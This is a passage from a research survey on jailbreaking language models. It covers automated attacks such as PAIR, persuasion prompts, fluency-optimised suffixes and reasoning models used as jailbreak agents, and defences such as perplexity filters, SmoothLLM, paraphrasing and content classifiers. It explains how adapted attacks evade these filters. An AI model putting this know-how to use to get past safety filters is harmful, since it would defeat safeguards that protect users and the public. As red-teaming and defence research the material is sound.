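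The 77 original templates had failed on 46 of the 100 requests put to Llama 2. Starting from the five templates that did best on that model, GPTFuzzer succeeded on all 46 with an average of 22 queries. Starting from all 77, it succeeded on 43 with an average of 178. The average of 22 excludes the 7,700 queries used to identify the five best templates, or about 167 for each of the 46 requests. With those included, the two approaches used about the same number of queries. Starting from templates that had never worked on Llama 2, GPTFuzzer still succeeded on 21 of the requests within 500 queries each.

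### Persuasion techniques

In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) compiled 40 persuasion techniques from social science research in fields such as psychology and marketing. The techniques include logical appeals, expert endorsement, emotional appeals and threats. They trained GPT-3.5 to rewrite a harmful request using a given technique, and called the result a persuasive adversarial prompt (PAP). The method needs only black-box access and makes little use of feedback. If a judge rejects the target's answer, the program tries the next technique in a new conversation instead of revising the failed prompt.

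The first version of the rewriting model was trained on 120 examples, all based on one harmful request, but it could rewrite requests on other subjects, and 93% of its prompts used the intended technique correctly. Zeng and colleagues sent GPT-3.5 33,600 of these prompts, covering 42 requests in 14 categories of harm. Logical appeals and appeals to authority worked best, with success rates above 60% in some categories, while threats did badly. The best technique depended on the subject. Negative emotional appeals worked better for political campaigning than for unauthorized legal advice, and the reverse was true of logical appeals. A model trained to resist only one or two techniques would therefore remain vulnerable to many requests.

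For the main test, the team retrained the rewriting model on 230 prompts that had succeeded. They ran up to ten trials for each of 50 requests, with up to 40 techniques per trial, for a maximum of 400 prompts per request. Within ten trials, PAP succeeded on 92% of requests for Llama 2 and GPT-4 and 94% for GPT-3.5. Within three trials, the rates were 68% for Llama 2, 86% for GPT-3.5, 88% for GPT-4 and zero for two early Claude models.

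Much of this success comes from the number of tries. If every prompt had the same independent 1.8% chance of working, 120 prompts would be enough for a success rate of 88%. But persuasion also did well compared with PAIR, which had a similar number of tries. With 40 parallel attempts of three rounds each, PAIR reached 30% on Llama 2, 42% on GPT-3.5 and 54% on GPT-4 in the same test.

PAIR's results across these papers show why published success rates are a poor basis for ranking methods.

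| Target of PAIR | Chao and colleagues | Mehrotra and colleagues | Zeng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 chat, 7B | 4% | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 56% | 42% |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 60% | 54% |

The three teams used different judges, and they did not all use the same requests or the same version of GPT-4. Such differences are common. Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine evaluation setups in earlier papers on automated attacks, and those papers rarely compared the same methods.

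### Stronger attackers and newer targets

All of those targets and attacker models are now old. Fluent attacks can improve without new jailbreaking research if a better language model writes the prompts. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 500 pairs of attacker and target models. More capable models were better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Success also correlated with high scores on social-science questions in a general knowledge test, which fits the results on persuasion. A developer who tests a new model with PAIR and a 2023 attacker model may therefore underestimate how often a current attacker model would succeed.

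Other evidence on the target's capability is mixed. Zeng and colleagues suggest that a more capable target may be easier to persuade because it understands arguments better, but their data give this little support. In three trials, their attack succeeded on 44 of 50 requests against GPT-4 and 43 against GPT-3.5, and after ten trials its success rate was slightly higher against GPT-3.5. Mazeika and colleagues found no correlation between size and robustness within six model families, which included models from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Robustness varied much more between families, so they concluded that training data and methods matter far more than size. This is compatible with the scaling result, since size within one family is only a rough guide to capability across many.

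Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, can run an attack with very little support. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) instructed four of them, including DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to jailbreak nine other models. The attackers planned and carried out whole conversations without further human help. At least one pairing of attacker and target succeeded on 97% of the 70 harmful requests, though a typical pairing succeeded less often. The main change since PAIR is that the attacker model no longer needs a program to manage parallel attempts and pass a judge's scores back to it.

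Newer attacks also use more argument over several turns. *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (2025) introduces TRIAL, which presents a harmful request as the lesser evil in an ethical dilemma. On 50 requests, it succeeded 76% of the time on DeepSeek-V3, 72% on GLM-4, 56% on GPT-4o and 36% on a Llama model. ActorAttack, another conversational method, matched it on Llama but reached only 40% to 52% on the others. TRIAL works by getting the target to weigh one harm against another, so teaching a model to reason about ethics does not automatically make it harder to jailbreak.

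### Optimizing for success and fluency together

An attacker who can see a model's output probabilities can include fluency in the objective. Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrompter*, look for the suffix *q* that minimizes

$$\underbrace{-\sum_{t}\gamma_t\log p_{\text{target}}(y_t\mid x,q,y_{<t})}_{\text{attack loss}}\;+\;\lambda\;\underbrace{\Bigl(-\sum_{i}\log p_{\text{base}}(q_i\mid x,q_{<i})\Bigr)}_{\text{fluency penalty}},$$

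where *x* is the harmful request and *y* the opening line that the attacker wants. The attack loss is the token-forcing loss with weights γ<sub>*t*</sub> = 1/*t*, which make the first words of the opening count most. The fluency penalty comes from a second, ordinary language model, and equals the number of suffix tokens times the logarithm of the suffix's perplexity. The weight λ sets how much attack loss the search will accept in return for more fluency.

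An invented example shows the effect of changing λ. Suppose the search has found three ten-token suffixes. The last three columns give the combined objective, and the search picks the suffix with the lowest value in each column.

| Suffix | Perplexity | Attack loss | Fluency penalty | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | 22,026 | 2 | 100 | **2** | 12 | 102 |
| Readable, with a pretext for the request | 20 | 5 | 30 | 5 | **8** | 35 |
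| Readable but bland | 4.5 | 12 | 15 | 12 | 13.5 | **27** |

When the fluency weight λ is zero, the search picks gibberish, as GCG does. When λ is between 3/70 (about 0.04) and 7/15 (about 0.47), it picks the readable pretext. Above that range, it picks a bland phrase that is very fluent but unlikely to jailbreak anything. An attacker therefore has to tune λ, and a value that suits one target may be too high for a model that is harder to break. The fluency penalty adds up over tokens, so it also discourages long suffixes, even fluent ones.

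Whatever the weight on the fluency penalty, the winning suffix has the lowest attack loss of all candidates that are at least as fluent. A weighted penalty therefore works much like a fluency limit, but it can waste effort when the attacker faces a filter with a fixed cutoff, because it keeps rewarding fluency beyond what the suffix needs to pass.

Paulus and colleagues train a language model, AdvPrompter, to write the suffixes instead of solving this problem separately for each request. In each round of training, a search uses the model's own predictions to propose tokens and keeps those that give a low combined objective. The model then trains on the resulting suffixes, which improves its proposals in the next round. Training needs the target's output probabilities but not its gradients. The finished model writes a suffix in one or two seconds, which makes it a fluent counterpart to AmpleGCG.

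BEAST, which Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute*, keeps its prompts fairly readable by limiting which tokens the search considers, without using a fluency penalty. It builds a suffix from left to right, keeping *k* partial versions at a time. For each version, it samples *k* possible next tokens from the target's own predictions, which favor natural continuations. It then scores all *k*<sup>2</sup> results (100 if *k* is 10) by how probable they make the desired opening, and keeps the best *k*. Increasing *k* has a similar effect to decreasing λ, because it gives the search more options, including less natural ones, but it also makes the search slower.

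On Vicuna-7B, using a single graphics processor, BEAST succeeded on 66% of requests in ten seconds per request, 89% in one minute and 98% in under three minutes. The best competing method reached 46% in one minute. These figures are based on lenient keyword matching and give the target five chances to comply.

COLD-Attack (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses gradients and so requires white-box access. It assigns an adjustable score to every possible token at every position and improves all positions together, whereas GCG changes one token at a time. Its objective is a weighted sum of terms for attack success, fluency and other properties the attacker may want, such as a particular tone. A language model then helps convert the scores into readable text.

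*Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (Xiu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) keeps COLD-Attack's style of optimization but drops the fixed opening line, which a safety-trained model is very unlikely to produce. The method samples the target's answers to the current prompt, picks one that is harmful and relevant, and adjusts the suffix to make that answer more likely. It then samples again, and lengthens the suffix only if progress stalls. It succeeded on every request against 40 open models with up to 32 billion parameters, after about 14 rounds on average. The strongest earlier gradient-based methods averaged a 53% success rate on four of these models.

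The perfect score should be discounted somewhat, because the scorer used to judge success had nearly the same criteria as the one used to guide the search. The method's penalty on the suffix is also optional, so the result does not show that fluent prompts can do equally well. The result does suggest that the fixed opening line limits many white-box attacks, whether they produce gibberish or fluent text.

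### Why fluent prompts work

The most influential explanation comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposes that safety training fails in two ways, called competing objectives and mismatched generalization.

Developers train a model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to refuse harmful requests. These competing objectives rarely conflict in ordinary use, but an attacker can write a prompt that makes them conflict. For example, a prompt might dictate how the answer must begin or forbid the usual phrases of refusal, so that the model cannot refuse in its normal way without disobeying an instruction. Role-play and persuasion create a similar conflict, because a helpful model normally stays in character and responds to reasoned appeals.

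Mismatched generalization arises because a model's general training covers far more kinds of text than its safety training. The model may understand a request in an unusual form but not have learned to refuse it. Wei and colleagues' clearest example is Base64. GPT-4 could read harmful requests in this encoding and sometimes answered them. The attack failed on GPT-3.5, a weaker model, because it could not read Base64 reliably.

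Results from the automated methods fit this second explanation. Yu and colleagues describe a template that worked on one version of GPT-3.5 and failed on the next, but worked on both once they added new text at the beginning. The update had apparently trained the model to refuse that template but not close variants of it. Zeng and colleagues found that persuasion worked less well on GPT-3.5 for hate and harassment than for fraud, and suggest that existing guidelines define hate and harassment more clearly. Persuasive writing is common in general training data, but persuasive requests for harmful help may be rare in safety training.

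The two failures are hard to separate in a fluent prompt. A role-play gives the model a reason to comply, and it also makes the request look less like the examples the model learned to refuse. The explanation is also easier to apply after an attack has worked than before. For instance, it does not predict that PAP would fail completely on the early Claude models. Zeng and colleagues suggested that Anthropic's use of AI feedback in training may be one reason, but they did not test this.

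### How far the explanation covers unreadable prompts

Competing objectives partly explain why GCG works. Once the model has begun to agree, its tendency to stay consistent with what it has already written works against refusal. But it remains unclear why a meaningless suffix makes the model begin to agree, since the suffix contains no instruction, role or argument that could compete with refusal.

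Mismatched generalization may partly explain why GCG works, since gibberish is rare in safety training, as Liao and Sun pointed out. But while Base64 puts the harmful request itself into an unfamiliar form, GCG leaves the request in plain language, which safety training covers, and adds unfamiliar text after it. The particular tokens in that text clearly matter too, because otherwise any random string would work and attackers would not need a search.

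Lin and colleagues suggest that both kinds of prompt may work by drawing the model's focus away from the words that reveal a request's purpose. They asked Llama 2 to name the intent behind a request for bomb-making instructions, then removed parts of the text one at a time to measure each part's effect on the answer. In the plain request, the two most harmful words accounted for 58% of the total effect. After the team added a GCG suffix, those words accounted for 15% and the suffix for 63%. In a PAIR prompt, they accounted for 21% and the added text for 67%.

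Any added text would take some share of the total, however, and PAIR had added 130 tokens. Lin and colleagues provide a partial check on the effect of length by rearranging the added text. Swapping the two halves of the GCG suffix, which left its length and tokens unchanged, reduced its share from 63% to 40%. Swapping the text before and after the request in the PAIR prompt reduced the added text's share from 67% to 49%. Arrangement matters as well as length, at least in this one example.

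The attention study by Ben-Tov and colleagues suggests that the two kinds of prompt work differently, since GCG suffixes hijacked attention and fluent text mostly did not. The findings are compatible if both kinds obscure the harmful intent, fluent prompts by changing what the request appears to mean and GCG suffixes by drawing attention away from the request. In that case, training a model to recognize pretexts would help against fluent prompts but might do little against GCG suffixes.

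## What fluency filters detect

A GCG suffix looks so unlike ordinary writing that a filter can flag it without any information about the request's meaning. Fluency filters also need little compute, because the score comes from a small language model, a table of counts, or probabilities that the target model computes anyway. Researchers proposed the first ones in 2023, the year GCG appeared.

### The first perplexity filters

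In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) used GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, to measure the perplexity of about 1,400 prompts they had made with GCG, roughly 175,000 harmless prompts, and 79 jailbreaks that people had written for GPT-4. Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, and all those with a genuine optimized suffix scored above 200. The hand-written jailbreaks scored about the same as ordinary text.

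Some harmless prompts had perplexity ten times higher than the GCG prompts. They were mostly single words or short phrases containing code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. GCG prompts are longer because they contain a full request and a long suffix, so Alon and Kamfonas trained a small classifier on both perplexity and length. On test data, it caught 355 of 359 GCG prompts but none of 23 hand-written jailbreaks. Any cutoff low enough to catch the hand-written jailbreaks would also block a large share of ordinary prompts.

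In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) filtered prompts by their perplexity under the target model. They set the cutoff at the highest perplexity of any plainly worded request in a standard set of harmful requests, so that only text added by an attack would trigger the filter. The filter stopped at least 99% of GCG prompts on each of five open models, and a version that scored ten tokens at a time stopped all of them. But the plain filter also flagged 6% of ordinary instructions on average, and the ten-token version flagged 9%. Jain and colleagues considered this too many to block and suggested passing flagged prompts to other defenses.

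### False alarms when attacks are rare

Even a much lower false alarm rate causes problems if attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives a million prompts, and ten of them contain an unreadable suffix. Its filter catches all ten but also flags 0.1% of the innocent prompts. The service blocks about 1,000 innocent prompts to stop ten attacks, and only about 1% of its alarms are correct.

In general, let π be the share of prompts that are attacks, TPR the share of attacks that the filter catches, and FPR the share of innocent prompts that it flags. The share of alarms that are correct is

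$$\frac{\text{TPR}\cdot\pi}{\text{TPR}\cdot\pi+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\pi)}.$$

With ten attacks per million prompts, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.001% for half of the alarms to be correct. With 10,000 attacks per million, the original rate of 0.1% would be enough to make about 91% of the alarms correct. Tests that use equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts don't show this difference. At the 9% false alarm rate that Jain and colleagues measured, a million prompts would produce about 90,000 false alarms.

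### Why filters score short stretches

One strange token barely changes the perplexity of a long prompt, and a long prompt can hide a whole suffix in the same way. If a prompt has *n<sub>r</sub>* readable tokens with perplexity PPL<sub>*r*</sub> and *n<sub>s</sub>* suffix tokens with perplexity PPL<sub>*s*</sub>, its overall perplexity is

$$\text{PPL} = \text{PPL}_r^{\,n_r/(n_r+n_s)}\cdot\text{PPL}_s^{\,n_s/(n_r+n_s)}.$$

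If a 20-token suffix with a perplexity of 10,000 follows a 20-token request with a perplexity of 30, the whole prompt has a perplexity of about 550. If the suffix instead follows 400 tokens of equally readable text, the prompt's perplexity is only about 40, which is well within the normal range.

In *JailbreakBench* (2024), a public benchmark of attacks and defenses, GCG succeeded on 0% to 3% of requests across four models when a perplexity filter was in place. PRS, the random search attack that puts its suffix inside a long hand-written template, still succeeded on 61% to 88%, probably because the template diluted the suffix. The filter also let through many fluent prompts. On Vicuna, PAIR succeeded 69% of the time and hand-written jailbreaks 90%, although both did much worse on the other three models.

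Scoring short windows prevents dilution, since some windows fall entirely inside the suffix. But ordinary text also contains rare tokens, such as names and typing errors, and a very short window has too few other tokens to offset them. Long prompts are also more likely to cause a false alarm because they contain more windows. If each eight-token window had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a 1,000-token prompt divided into 125 windows would have a 12% chance of at least one. The real chance is probably lower because unusual passages tend to cluster.

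### A filter built from token pairs

The filter in the threat model of Boreiko and colleagues uses the simple model of token-pair counts mentioned earlier, which estimates the probability that token *b* follows token *a* from the counts *C*:

$$P(b\mid a)=\frac{C(a,b)}{C(a)}.$$

The model adds one to every pair's count so that unseen pairs do not get a probability of zero. An eight-token window contains seven pairs, and its score is

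$$\text{PPL}_2(w_1,\dots,w_8)=\left(\prod_{i=2}^{8}\frac{1}{P(w_i\mid w_{i-1})}\right)^{1/7}.$$

The filter moves this window along the prompt and rejects the prompt if any window scores above 38,276. Boreiko and colleagues chose that cutoff because 99.9% of windows from ordinary text scored below it. About 99.9% of prompts in a separate set of instructions also passed, but these averaged only 30 tokens, so the result is weak evidence of how often long documents would pass. Token pairs worked better than longer sequences because most longer sequences are too rare to count reliably, even in a trillion tokens.

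A simple lookup table is faster than a neural network, gives the same score whatever the target model, and shows exactly which pairs made a prompt fail the filter. Boreiko and colleagues wanted a common standard for comparing attacks, and perplexity under each target's own probabilities would have set a different limit for every model.

The cutoff is very permissive. It is higher than 32,000, the perplexity of guessing at random among the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary, so a window can pass even if the pair model gives it a lower probability than random guessing would. For example, if common pairs have a probability of 1/10 and unseen pairs one in a billion, a window with three unseen pairs and four common ones scores about 27,000 and passes. Replacing one of the common pairs with a fourth unseen pair raises the score to about 370,000, and the window fails.

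The 99.9% figure also applies mainly to English. The filter had high rejection rates for translated HarmBench requests in Finnish and Spanish. It also rejected more than half of those in Hungarian, Polish and Czech, 38% in French, 29% in German and 17% in Turkish. It rejected 1% or fewer in Russian, Japanese, Chinese and Korean.

Boreiko and colleagues link the errors to languages with complex word forms and to tokenizers designed around English. Complex word forms can't fully explain the errors, since French did worse than Turkish and Russian. The tokenizer may split text in other scripts into pieces so small that pairs of them recur often enough to look normal. If only 1% of the million prompts in the earlier example were in French, a 38% rejection rate would add about 3,800 false alarms.

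### Attacks adapted to the filter

Boreiko and colleagues ran five attacks on ten open models with up to 13 billion parameters. They ran each attack first unchanged, then adapted to keep only candidate prompts that the filter would pass. The table gives average success rates.

| Attack | No filter | Filter, attack unchanged | Filter, attack adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 1% | 24% |
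| AutoDAN (genetic) | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 9% | 10% |

The filter stopped nearly all unreadable prompts from attackers who had not planned for it. Once attackers adapted, it lowered the success rate of PRS by only seven percentage points and that of GCG by four. A developer who tested only the original attacks would therefore greatly overestimate how much the filter protects.

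Jain and colleagues were more hopeful in 2023. They added a perplexity penalty to GCG's loss. At the largest penalty weight where the attack still worked at all, only 20% of the prompts passed the ten-token filter. They concluded that the optimizers available then could not find suffixes that were both effective and low in perplexity, but noted that better optimizers might.

Boreiko and colleagues succeeded with a fixed limit instead of a penalty, so their search did not make suffixes more fluent than necessary. Their pair filter was also much easier to pass. It flagged about 0.1% of instruction prompts, while the ten-token filter of Jain and colleagues flagged 9% of ordinary instructions. The two results are therefore compatible, and they suggest that a perplexity filter can resist adaptive attacks if the developer accepts many false alarms.

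Boreiko and colleagues found the same trade-off when they tightened their cutoff. With a cutoff that passes 95% of ordinary text, adapted PRS struggled to exceed a 25% success rate on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. If 5% of ordinary prompts failed at that cutoff, a service that received a million of them would block about 50,000.

They also tested whether the target model's own perplexity, which depends on all the preceding text, filters better than token pairs. This test used 50 requests to the same Llama 2 model, with each cutoff set to pass 99.9% of ordinary text.

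| Filter | Success of adapted PRS | Median computation (arithmetic operations) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 3.4 × 10<sup>16</sup> |
| Token pairs | 62% | 5.2 × 10<sup>16</sup> |
| Target's own perplexity, in windows | 62% | 2.3 × 10<sup>17</sup> |

The attack needed about 4.5 times as much computation against the more sophisticated filter as against the pair filter, but it was no less successful. Boreiko and colleagues see this as false security, since the model looks robust only to attackers who run out of computing power. Jain and colleagues argue that real attackers have limited budgets, so a defense is useful if it greatly increases the computation an attack needs. But even the larger amount is below the limit of 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations for each Claudini attack on OpenAI's safeguard model, so the extra computation would deter few determined attackers.

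### Whether optimization beats attacks built for fluency

Boreiko and colleagues conclude that PRS and GCG, once adapted, outperform attacks that were designed to be fluent. The averages support this, but most of the lead comes from PRS, which is partly a fluent attack. Its optimizer writes only a 25-token suffix, and the hand-written template around that suffix can jailbreak some models on its own. PRS's 82% success rate therefore reflects both human writing and optimization.

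GCG has no template, and it beat AutoDAN by only 24% to 19% on average. That lead came from the six Llama chat models, where adapted GCG averaged 13% and AutoDAN 2%. On the other four models, AutoDAN led by 46% to 40%. AutoDAN was also at a disadvantage because it does poorly against strong standing instructions, and every target received Llama 2's safety instructions.

The 13% for PAIR probably understates what a current attacker model could do, because Boreiko and colleagues used Mixtral, a 2023 model, and gave it 20 conversations of up to three prompts for each request. They also left out persuasion and TAP, two fluent methods that did better than PAIR when their own developers tested them.

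Passing the filter did not make the optimized prompts readable either. On the smaller Llama 2 model, adaptation reduced the median pair score of PRS prompts from about 12 million to 36,045, just under the cutoff. Their median perplexity under Llama 2 itself fell from about 784,000 to 56,000, still higher than random guessing would give. An adapted suffix printed in the paper is a jumble of mostly common English words and fragments that a human reader would notice immediately. The experiment shows that attackers can get gibberish past a permissive statistical filter, but not how well optimized text would work if it also had to make sense to a reader.

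### Tracking sustained changes in uncertainty

Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, designed a detector for optimized suffixes that read more naturally. Their method, CPD Online, measures how uncertain the target model is about each token before reading it. This uncertainty is the entropy

$$H_t=-\sum_{v}p(v\mid x_{<t})\log p(v\mid x_{<t}),$$

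where the sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary. Entropy is low when the model strongly expects one particular token and high when many tokens seem plausible. Unlike perplexity, it does not depend on which token actually comes next.

The developer's standing instructions supply a baseline. CPD Online takes the median entropy of their tokens, μ, and a measure of its normal variation, σ, and then keeps a running total over the user's message:

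$$Z_t=\frac{H_t-\mu}{\sigma},\qquad W_t=\max(0,\;W_{t-1}+Z_t).$$

The detector raises an alarm when the running total *W<sub>t</sub>* reaches a threshold, which was 43.9 in the published illustrations for Llama 2. One token with an entropy five units above the baseline adds five to the total, and ten tokens half a unit below the baseline cancel that increase. A suffix that keeps entropy one unit above the baseline triggers the alarm after 44 tokens. A sustained shift can therefore trigger the alarm even if no single token looks strange. In the experiments, GCG suffixes raised the total abruptly, while more fluent suffixes raised it gradually.

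For each of six open models, Alshaalan and Rodrigues used 1,012 prompts with suffixes from GCG and from four methods that produce more fluent text. They chose 1,012 harmless prompts whose perplexities covered a similar range to those of the fluent attacks, so a detector using the perplexity of the whole prompt could do no better than chance. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1, and flagging every prompt scores 0.67 in this test.

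| Target model | Best short-window perplexity filter | CPD Online |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Llama 2, 13B | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Vicuna, 7B | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Vicuna, 13B | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 0.80 | 0.85 |

The improvement came more from adding up evidence over many tokens than from using entropy. On the smaller Llama 2 model, a running total of each token's negative log probability, the quantity that perplexity averages, scored 0.87, better than the entropy version. Alshaalan and Rodrigues kept entropy because the standing instructions provide a natural baseline for it.

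CPD Online also located suffixes well. On the smaller Llama 2 model, about 80% of the prompts it flagged were attacks, and it flagged all of these inside the suffix. Because the test had equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, this implies that it flagged roughly one in five harmless prompts. The harmless set was deliberately difficult, so ordinary traffic should cause fewer false alarms, but the rate is far too high for blocking prompts outright.

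CPD Online lost its advantage over short-window filters when Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose the threshold without examples of the attack they were testing. It then averaged 0.45 to 0.49, and the best window filters averaged 0.47 to 0.51. Both scores were lower than in the main result partly because each of these tests contained far more harmless prompts than attacks. New attacks are common in practice, so these tests are probably a better guide to real use than the main result.

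Alshaalan and Rodrigues suggest using the detector to decide which prompts need a slower check by Llama Guard, Meta's content classifier, which took about half a second per prompt. In a stream of 17,297 prompts that included 724 attacks, this avoided 34% to 42% of the calls to the classifier without lowering the F1 score. But every attack in the stream had an optimized suffix. A hand-written jailbreak that kept entropy near the baseline would not be sent to the classifier, which might have caught it. They also warn that attackers could optimize suffixes to avoid large changes in entropy. The pair filter's results suggest that scores against unadapted attacks will overstate how well the detector works against adapted ones.

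### Disturbing or rewriting the prompt

Some defenses change the prompt to break the attack instead of detecting it. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found that randomly replacing 10% of the characters in a GCG suffix reduced its success rate to below 1% on Vicuna and Llama 2. Their defense makes several copies of each prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and has the model answer every copy. A judge labels each answer as harmful or not, and the system returns an answer that matches the majority label.

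Let α be the probability that the changes to one copy defeat the attack. With *N* copies, the defense succeeds if at least half of them give safe answers, which has probability

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

With ten copies, an α of 0.8 gives a 99% chance of stopping the attack, but an α of 0.3 gives only 15%. Voting therefore strengthens the defense against fragile prompts but weakens it against sturdy ones. A fluent jailbreak is likely to be sturdy, because some typing errors usually leave a story or an argument intelligible to a model.

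The measured results fit this account. Chao and colleagues found that both SmoothLLM and a perplexity filter reduced PAIR's success much less than GCG's, even though PAIR had written its prompts against an undefended model. *JailbreakBench* reports that PRS, which combines a readable template with a fragile suffix, succeeded under SmoothLLM on 68% and 56% of requests on two models but on 4% or fewer on the other two. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) warns that changing characters can also make ordinary requests incomprehensible. SmoothLLM also requires more computation, since using ten copies means generating ten answers to every prompt.

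Paraphrasing changes a prompt's wording but is meant to keep its meaning. Jain and colleagues had GPT-3.5 paraphrase prompts that contained GCG suffixes before giving them to three open models.

| Target model | GCG suffix | GCG suffix, then paraphrase | Plain request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, 7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco, 7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca, 7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

In each case, paraphrasing removed the effect of the suffix and brought the success rate close to that of the plain request. The target model still had to refuse the request itself. Alpaca complied with nearly all plain requests, so paraphrasing did little to protect it. A good paraphrase of a fluent jailbreak would also preserve the pretext or argument that makes it work, though the model doing the paraphrasing may sometimes refuse.

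Paraphrasing every prompt lowered the quality of ordinary answers by about 10% to 15%. Jain and colleagues also showed that an adaptive attack is possible by using GCG's optimizer to find an input that made a Llama 2 paraphraser reproduce a ten-token adversarial string exactly. The attack required access to the paraphraser's weights, which a commercial provider could keep private.

A milder defense splits the prompt's tokens into smaller pieces without changing the text. This reduced GCG's success from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, but it did not help on Falcon, another open model. It also made Vicuna slightly more likely to answer plain harmful requests, perhaps because safety training had rarely included text split this way.

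### Very short fluent suffixes

All of these defenses work best against long, strange suffixes. Jain and colleagues found early signs of this when they tested GCG with a perplexity penalty at different suffix lengths. Ten-token suffixes passed the ten-token filter 32% of the time, compared with 17% for 20-token suffixes. The shorter suffixes also jailbroke the models more often.

On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the suffixes produced by Xiu and colleagues' Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack averaged only 3.16 tokens, and some were bland everyday phrases. The table compares its success rates with those of GCG and COLD-Attack. COLD-Attack also uses a search that rewards fluency, but its suffixes are 20 tokens long.

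| Defense | GCG | COLD-Attack | Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 35% | 100% |
| Perplexity filter | 0% | 26% | 87% |
| SmoothLLM | 2% | 1% | 99% |
| Paraphrasing | 12% | 4% | 98% |

The perplexity filter scored three tokens at a time, with a cutoff that about 1% of harmless prompts would exceed. Even such short windows rarely contained anything unusual enough to trigger it. COLD-Attack's suffixes often passed this filter too, but SmoothLLM and paraphrasing stopped nearly all of them, so fluency alone was not enough to get past every defense. Xiu and colleagues argue that a short, meaningful phrase gets past SmoothLLM and paraphrasing because random changes often miss it and a paraphrase keeps its meaning.

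CPD Online would probably miss these suffixes too, although Alshaalan and Rodrigues did not test any this short. Three tokens would each have to raise the running total by nearly 15 to reach the threshold of 43.9, unless the request before them had already brought it close.

It is less clear how much the short suffixes contribute to the attack's success. In this comparison, the method sampled a new answer in each of up to 30 rounds. Without a defense, at least half of the requests to Llama 3 succeeded in the first round. Repeated sampling of plain requests had already produced high success rates on Llama 2, and a request with three ordinary words added is almost a plain request. If repeated sampling explains much of the result, a stricter fluency filter would not help, because it would have to block plainly worded requests.

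## What content classifiers detect

A content classifier can block a short, plainly worded harmful request that a fluency filter would miss because the wording isn't unusual. It can also check the model's answer, where a fluency filter would be of little use because harmful answers usually read as ordinary text.

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) sorts such defenses by where they act. Input classifiers check the prompt before the model answers. Output classifiers check the answer, so they must wait for at least part of it. Internal detectors monitor the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) or related signals such as gradients, so they require access to the model's internals, which its developer has.

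Llama Guard, Meta's open classifier, can check prompts or answers. Meta made the first version by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a list of harm categories. It labels a text safe or unsafe and names the category of any harm it finds. When it checks an answer, it also considers the prompt. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested Llama Guard on 417 plainly worded harmful requests and 417 harmless ones on matching topics. It flagged 96% of the harmful requests and 6% of the harmless ones.

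### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Anthropic's classifiers cover a narrower range of harm, mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules describing prohibited and permitted content. The rules for chemical weapons prohibit help with producing listed agents but permit school chemistry and advice on storing household chemicals. Developers can change what the classifiers cover by editing the rules and generating new training data.

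To produce that data, developers have a language model without refusal training write requests that fit each rule, and answers to them. They then translate and paraphrase the examples and apply known jailbreak techniques to them, so the classifiers learn to give a request the same label when it is written in different styles. Another model generates more attacks from descriptions of existing ones, and a pool of harmless text helps limit false alarms.

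The input classifier reads the whole prompt and predicts a label. The output classifier estimates after every token whether the complete answer will be harmful, and stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Because the system cannot take back text that the user has already seen, training gradually shifts toward using the highest estimate so far:

$$p_t=\max_{s\le t}\sigma(z_s),$$

where *z<sub>s</sub>* is the raw score after token *s* and σ converts it to a probability. A harmless ending then cannot cancel an earlier alarm. In a test on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, the output classifier stopped 117 only after they had already revealed harmful information.

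Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly all questions in a domain. About 183 people actively participated, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports showed the model answering all ten test questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model, though nine showed it answering more than six. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so its strength may have come largely from being stricter than any commercial service could accept.

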